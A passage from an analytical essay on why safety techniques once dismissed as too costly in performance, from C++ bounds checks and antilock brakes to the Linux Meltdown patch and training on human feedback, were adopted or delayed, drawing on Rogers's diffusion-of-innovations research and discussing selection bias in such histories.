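| Web encryption | Total system cost ten times higher | 3.4–9 times fewer pages served (about 2002); under 1% of processor load (2010) | Unclear | 2010, for Gmail | Faster processors, leaner software, a break-in at Google |
| Bounds checks in the C++ library | "Too slow", no figure | 0.9% on one loop (2013); 0.3% across Google (2024) | 2013 or earlier | 2024, at Google | Tests on live services, better compilers |
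| Bounds checks on every C pointer | "Too slow", no figure | 67% slower (2009); 5.4 times as long (2014) | Not yet | Not yet | No change |
| Rust | "Too slow" (of safe languages in general) | Very little, no overall figure | 2015 | Not yet | No change in most projects |
| Antilock brakes, trucks | Regulator: little; some operators: dangerous | 48–65% of devices faulty (1974–76); ordinary brakes kept working in 420 of 421 incidents (1988–93) | Late 1980s | 1997, new US tractors | A fleet study, then a legal requirement |
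| Antilock brakes, cars | No evidence | Stops 5% shorter on dry concrete, 28% longer on gravel | 1978 | 1994, over half of new US cars | Growing demand from buyers |
| Stability control | No evidence | 2.1 pounds of weight, 2.6 gallons of fuel over a car's life | 1995 | 2011, US | Crash studies, then a legal requirement |
| Training on human feedback | Weaker models, no figure | 18 points lost on one test, then none | 2020 | 2022, at OpenAI | Developers repaired the loss; customers preferred the result |
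| Constrained reinforcement learning | No evidence | 70–76% of reward in Safety Gym | Unclear | Not yet | No change |

Only the web encryption row has a number for how much performance practitioners expected to lose, and that number is one designer's guess, recalled by somebody else. Three rows have no record of what practitioners expected. The claim that they overestimated the performance loss therefore depends mostly on remarks like "too slow", which are hard to compare with a measurement.

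### Measurement and better engineering

Bounds checks and truck brakes best fit the explanation that measurement in real use changed practitioners' minds. Carruth changed his position on bounds checks while Google was timing them on live services, and truck operators dropped their opposition in principle to antilock brakes after the fleet study. But someone had to be willing to pay for the measurements, and for truck brakes that took ten years.

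Other cases suggest that adoption did not depend on measurement. American car buyers adopted antilock brakes before good crash statistics existed, and most new cars still had them after the statistics proved disappointing. Google switched Gmail to web encryption before publishing its figures on it. Sound measurements can also prolong a delay, as early tests of encryption and C pointer checks probably did.

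Better engineering explains why later tests came out differently. This explanation fits web encryption, truck brakes and human feedback, and every technique in the table that became a default reduced performance only slightly by the time it did. But a small performance loss was not enough by itself for quick adoption, since stability control and Rust still spread slowly.

### Danger, law and customers

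Sometimes practitioners change their minds because going without a technique becomes more damaging. In January 2010, Google switched Gmail to https in the same week that it disclosed a break-in by attackers based in China, though it said it had been studying the change for months. Mercedes made stability control standard on all its cars within about two years of the A-Class tipping over. This explanation fits memory-safe languages poorly, because years of serious vulnerabilities did not lead programmers to abandon C and C++. It doesn't fit training with human feedback either, since no disaster preceded its adoption.

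Antilock brakes on trucks and stability control became standard just after the law required them. But the first American truck-brake standard was also compulsory, and it failed in *Paccar v. NHTSA*. Many manufacturers were already fitting the equipment when both of the later rules arrived. The stability control rule mainly added it to cheaper cars whose makers had not yet fitted it. Antilock brakes in cars, bounds checks and human feedback all spread without a law.

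Customers' preferences explain the adoption of human feedback very well and that of antilock brakes in cars fairly well, although many buyers probably expected more from the brakes than they got. Preferences explain little about the adoption of bounds checks, which a program's users can't see. Customers may even prefer the less safe product, as OpenAI had reason to fear when it considered a watermark for ChatGPT.

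These changes often happened together, so the dates don't show how much each one contributed. For example, Congress ordered new work on truck brakes while the fleet study was still running. With nine cases and five explanations, it is also easy to find a combination that fits every case. The table can still rule out the simplest account, in which engineers learn that a technique barely reduces performance and promptly adopt it.

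### Rogers on preventive innovations

The sociologist Everett Rogers found that the spread of new ideas and products depends heavily on how people see them. He identified five attributes that matter: relative advantage (how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces), trialability (how easily people can try it on a small scale), observability (how easily they can see its results), compatibility with their habits and values, and complexity, which slows adoption. *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, a study of cancer screening that used Rogers's theory, attributes 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates to these five factors. In much of this research, however, people were rating innovations they had already adopted, and they may have rated them highly because they had chosen them.

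Safety techniques tend to do poorly on these attributes. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, defined a preventive innovation as one that usually requires action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and argued that such innovations spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. The 2010 chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. The reward is also hard to see; for example, a driver whom stability control saved from a crash may never know it.

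This helps to explain the different delays in the table. Someone who tries a model trained on human feedback sees a better answer within a minute, so the technique hardly seems preventive to the user. An early buyer of antilock brakes paid for them up front but saw the benefit only in an emergency. Software has a further disadvantage because it is generally harder to observe than hardware, according to *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale for reinvention, relative advantage, compatibility, complexity*. Google's bounds checks partly avoided this problem because engineers could try them on a few services at a time and soon saw the bugs they caught.

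Research on ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how organisations should manage information security, gives Rogers some support. Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, notes that organisations adopted it more slowly than scholars and practitioners had expected. *International Diffusion of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2020) compared 57 countries from 2006 to 2017 and found more adoption in cultures that give more weight to the future, as one would expect if delayed rewards put people off. But adoption was also higher in countries with more developed information technology and in more hierarchical and collectivist cultures, so patience explains only part of the difference.

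A Finnish survey seems to contradict Rogers. In *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023) asked 284 people whether they intended to rent a solar panel or buy solar electricity. People who rated the preventive side of solar power highly, meaning its help in limiting climate change, were more willing to sign up, although the researchers had expected this quality to reduce interest. These ratings predicted intentions slightly better than relative advantage did. Trialability and observability had no statistically significant effect. All the factors together explained only about 22% of the variation in intentions.

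The result is weaker evidence against Rogers than it looks. Rogers compared preventive innovations with other innovations, while the survey compared people's opinions of a single innovation, solar power. Solar power could appeal more to people who think it prevents harm and still spread more slowly than a product with an immediate reward. The respondents were also visitors to an electricity company's website, and they stated an intention without having to act on it. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen suggest that Finnish attitudes to climate change, and the feeling of benefiting immediately, may explain the result.

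### The Meltdown patches

The defence against Meltdown was adopted without a long delay even though people expected it to reduce performance, so such a belief is not enough on its own to cause one. Meltdown was a flaw in most Intel processors and a few others, and it became public in January 2018. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. On the affected chips, a program could use this early work to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. The processor discarded the forbidden result but left traces in its cache, and an attacker could recover the data by timing later reads.

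The defence is called page table isolation. A page table is the map that a processor uses to find a program's memory. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's map, but the patch gives the kernel a separate one. Whenever a program calls the kernel, for example to read a file, the processor has to switch maps and then switch back.

Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, timed each switch at 206 processor cycles on a 2014 Intel design. The instructions for entering and leaving the kernel took only 49 and 40. The direct slowdown depends on how often a program makes these requests:

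share of time lost ≈ requests per second × 412 / cycles per second

On a 2.4 GHz processor, this loss is about 0.17% at 10,000 requests a second and about 1.3% at 75,000. The real loss can be several times higher, because switching maps may also clear the processor's record of where things are in memory. A processor feature called PCID avoids much of this extra loss by labelling the entries in that record so that the processor can keep them.

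People expected the Linux patch for Meltdown to slow computers down a lot. In early January, Phoronix's *Initial Benchmarks Of The Performance Impact Resulting From Linux's x86 Security Changes* cited estimates of a 5% to 30% slowdown. Gregg (2018), a performance engineer at Netflix, reported in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* never having seen larger slowdowns from a kernel change. Other early tests came from Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, and ISC, which makes BIND 9, a program that looks up internet addresses. The Last Pickle's *Meltdown's Impact on Cassandra Latency* (2018) covered Cassandra, a widely used database.

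| Workload | Slowdown from the Meltdown patch | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | Too small to separate from other variation | ISC |
| Netflix's cloud systems | 0.1–6% expected, under 2% after tuning | Gregg |
| MySQL database | 3–5% | Gregg |
| Elasticsearch | About 4% for indexing, up to 16% at worst | Elastic |
| Cassandra database | At least 20% longer to respond | The Last Pickle |
| An application under a stress test | 25% | Gregg |
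| Artificial test that constantly calls the kernel | Over 800% | Gregg |

The highest figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but several of the others were well above what C++ programmers had refused to accept for bounds checks. Operators installed the patch anyway. Linux had included it in a test release at the end of December. Amazon updated its cloud computers on 4 January and again on 12 January, according to Ubuntu Wiki, and Netflix had the patch in production by 9 February. Red Hat's *Speculative Execution Exploit Performance Impacts* shows that the company turned it on by default in its version of Linux, but let customers switch it off. These were large organisations with specialist staff, and owners of ordinary computers may have been slower to install it.

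The slowdown soon shrank. Red Hat tested the patches for Meltdown together with those for Spectre, a related group of flaws. In January, the patches slowed transaction databases and similar work by 8–19%, and programs that mostly calculate by 2–5%. Improvements later reduced those slowdowns to 4–8% and 1–2%. By November, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) described the Meltdown patch's effect as almost negligible on systems with PCID.

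Tuning could make a patched machine faster than it was before the patch. In one of Gregg's tests, with 5,000 requests a second, the patch caused a 2.1% loss without PCID and 0.5% with it. Adding huge pages, which are larger blocks of memory, turned this into a 3.0% gain. Huge pages would presumably have sped up an unpatched machine as well, so the gain doesn't show that the patch itself caused no slowdown.

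New hardware then removed the slowdown from the Meltdown patch. Behrens tested eight processors, turning the defences off one at a time. In tests that call the kernel heavily, the patch slowed older Intel chips by about 10%. Newer chips don't have the flaw, so Linux leaves the patch off. All the default defences together slowed the same tests by more than 30% on older Intel chips but by less than 3% on the latest. In a web browser, the total slowdown stayed between about 15% and 25%, because most of it came from defences against flaws that new chips still had. Anyone who had waited for new processors instead of using the Meltdown patch would have left their machines open to attack for a year or more, and would then have had to buy the processors.

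The belief that a safety technique will slow programs down is therefore not enough to delay its adoption for long, even when tests confirm the slowdown. The danger was unusually plain in this case, because demonstrations of password theft were already online and cloud companies ran programs for many strangers on the same machines. Those companies would have borne much of the harm (a high s in the earlier inequality) and had almost nothing to rewrite (a low M). A few kernel developers could also decide for everyone who installed the usual updates, whereas supporters of Rust have to persuade thousands of programmers one at a time.

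### Defences that Linux left off

The same developers did refuse other defences because of the slowdown. Speculative Store Bypass, a flaw discovered a few months after Meltdown, can reveal values that a program has just written to memory. The only general defence is a processor setting that slowed one financial benchmark by up to 34% in Behrens's tests, and the slowdown was getting worse on newer chips. Linux uses the setting only for programs that request it, because of this slowdown and because the flaw is hard to exploit. Until January 2022, it also turned the setting on automatically for some programs that isolate untrusted code, including Firefox.

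Complete protection against several of these flaws would require clearing parts of the processor's memory very often and stopping other tasks on the same core. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a Linux Plumbers Conference talk summary, calls the resulting slowdown unacceptable in realistic use. The speakers had an interest in saying so because they were promoting a faster alternative, but Linux's defaults reflect a similar judgment. Performance loss did delay adoption here, where the danger seemed smaller and the slowdown larger than with Meltdown.

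One defence showed that an old belief about speed was out of date. To save time, operating systems used to delay saving a program's floating-point registers, which are used for arithmetic with fractional numbers, until another program needed them. When researchers found that this could leak data, Linux began saving the registers at every switch between programs. Some workloads got faster, because modern processors have special instructions for saving registers. Developers might have discovered this years earlier, but they had no reason to question the old method until researchers found the leak.

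### The selection problem

The cases in the table are a biased sample of safety techniques. When a technique that engineers once refused turns out to have low overhead, one of its supporters usually writes about it, but when the overhead stays high, people mostly stop discussing it. For example, Keaton and Seacord found that full checking of C pointers had high overhead, but few people cite them as evidence that engineers were right.

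Suppose, for example, that engineers reject 100 techniques as too slow, and are right about 70 and wrong about 30. Later writers describe 20 of the mistakes but only 5 of the sound decisions. A reader of all 25 accounts would conclude that engineers were wrong 80% of the time, when the true figure was 30%.

Rogers called a similar problem in research on innovations "pro-innovation bias". Researchers tend to study innovations that spread, partly because failures leave fewer traces, and to assume that everyone should have adopted them sooner. A history of delayed adoption also leaves out safety techniques that engineers accepted at once, such as the Meltdown patch, so it makes the fear of losing performance look more influential than it is.

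A fair sample would have to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every defence presented at the main security conferences in one year or every device that a road safety regulator considered in one decade. Researchers would need a dated record of what practitioners expected to lose. They would then have to follow every technique for the same number of years, including those that disappeared, and measure early and late versions on the same work at the same level of protection.

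Even then, a rejected technique may stay slow only because nobody works on it, as Carruth described with bounds checks. To account for this, researchers would have to record how much engineering work each technique received, or choose some of the rejected ones at random and pay skilled engineers to improve them.

The defences against processor flaws are closer to a fair sample than most of the table, because each new flaw forces a decision that anyone can look up. Behrens lists 15 defences and whether Linux used them by default on each of eight processors. Linux used 12 on at least one processor and left out the other 3 because of their effect on performance. Tests confirmed the slowdown from one of these, the defence against Speculative Store Bypass. Another, against one form of Spectre, required a slow operation at every entry to the kernel, but later Intel chips offered a version that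 needs it only once, at startup. The third was to switch off hyperthreading, which lets one core run two tasks at once. Behrens expected a large slowdown from this but did not measure it. Three decisions about one operating system are far too few to estimate how often such concerns about performance prove correct.
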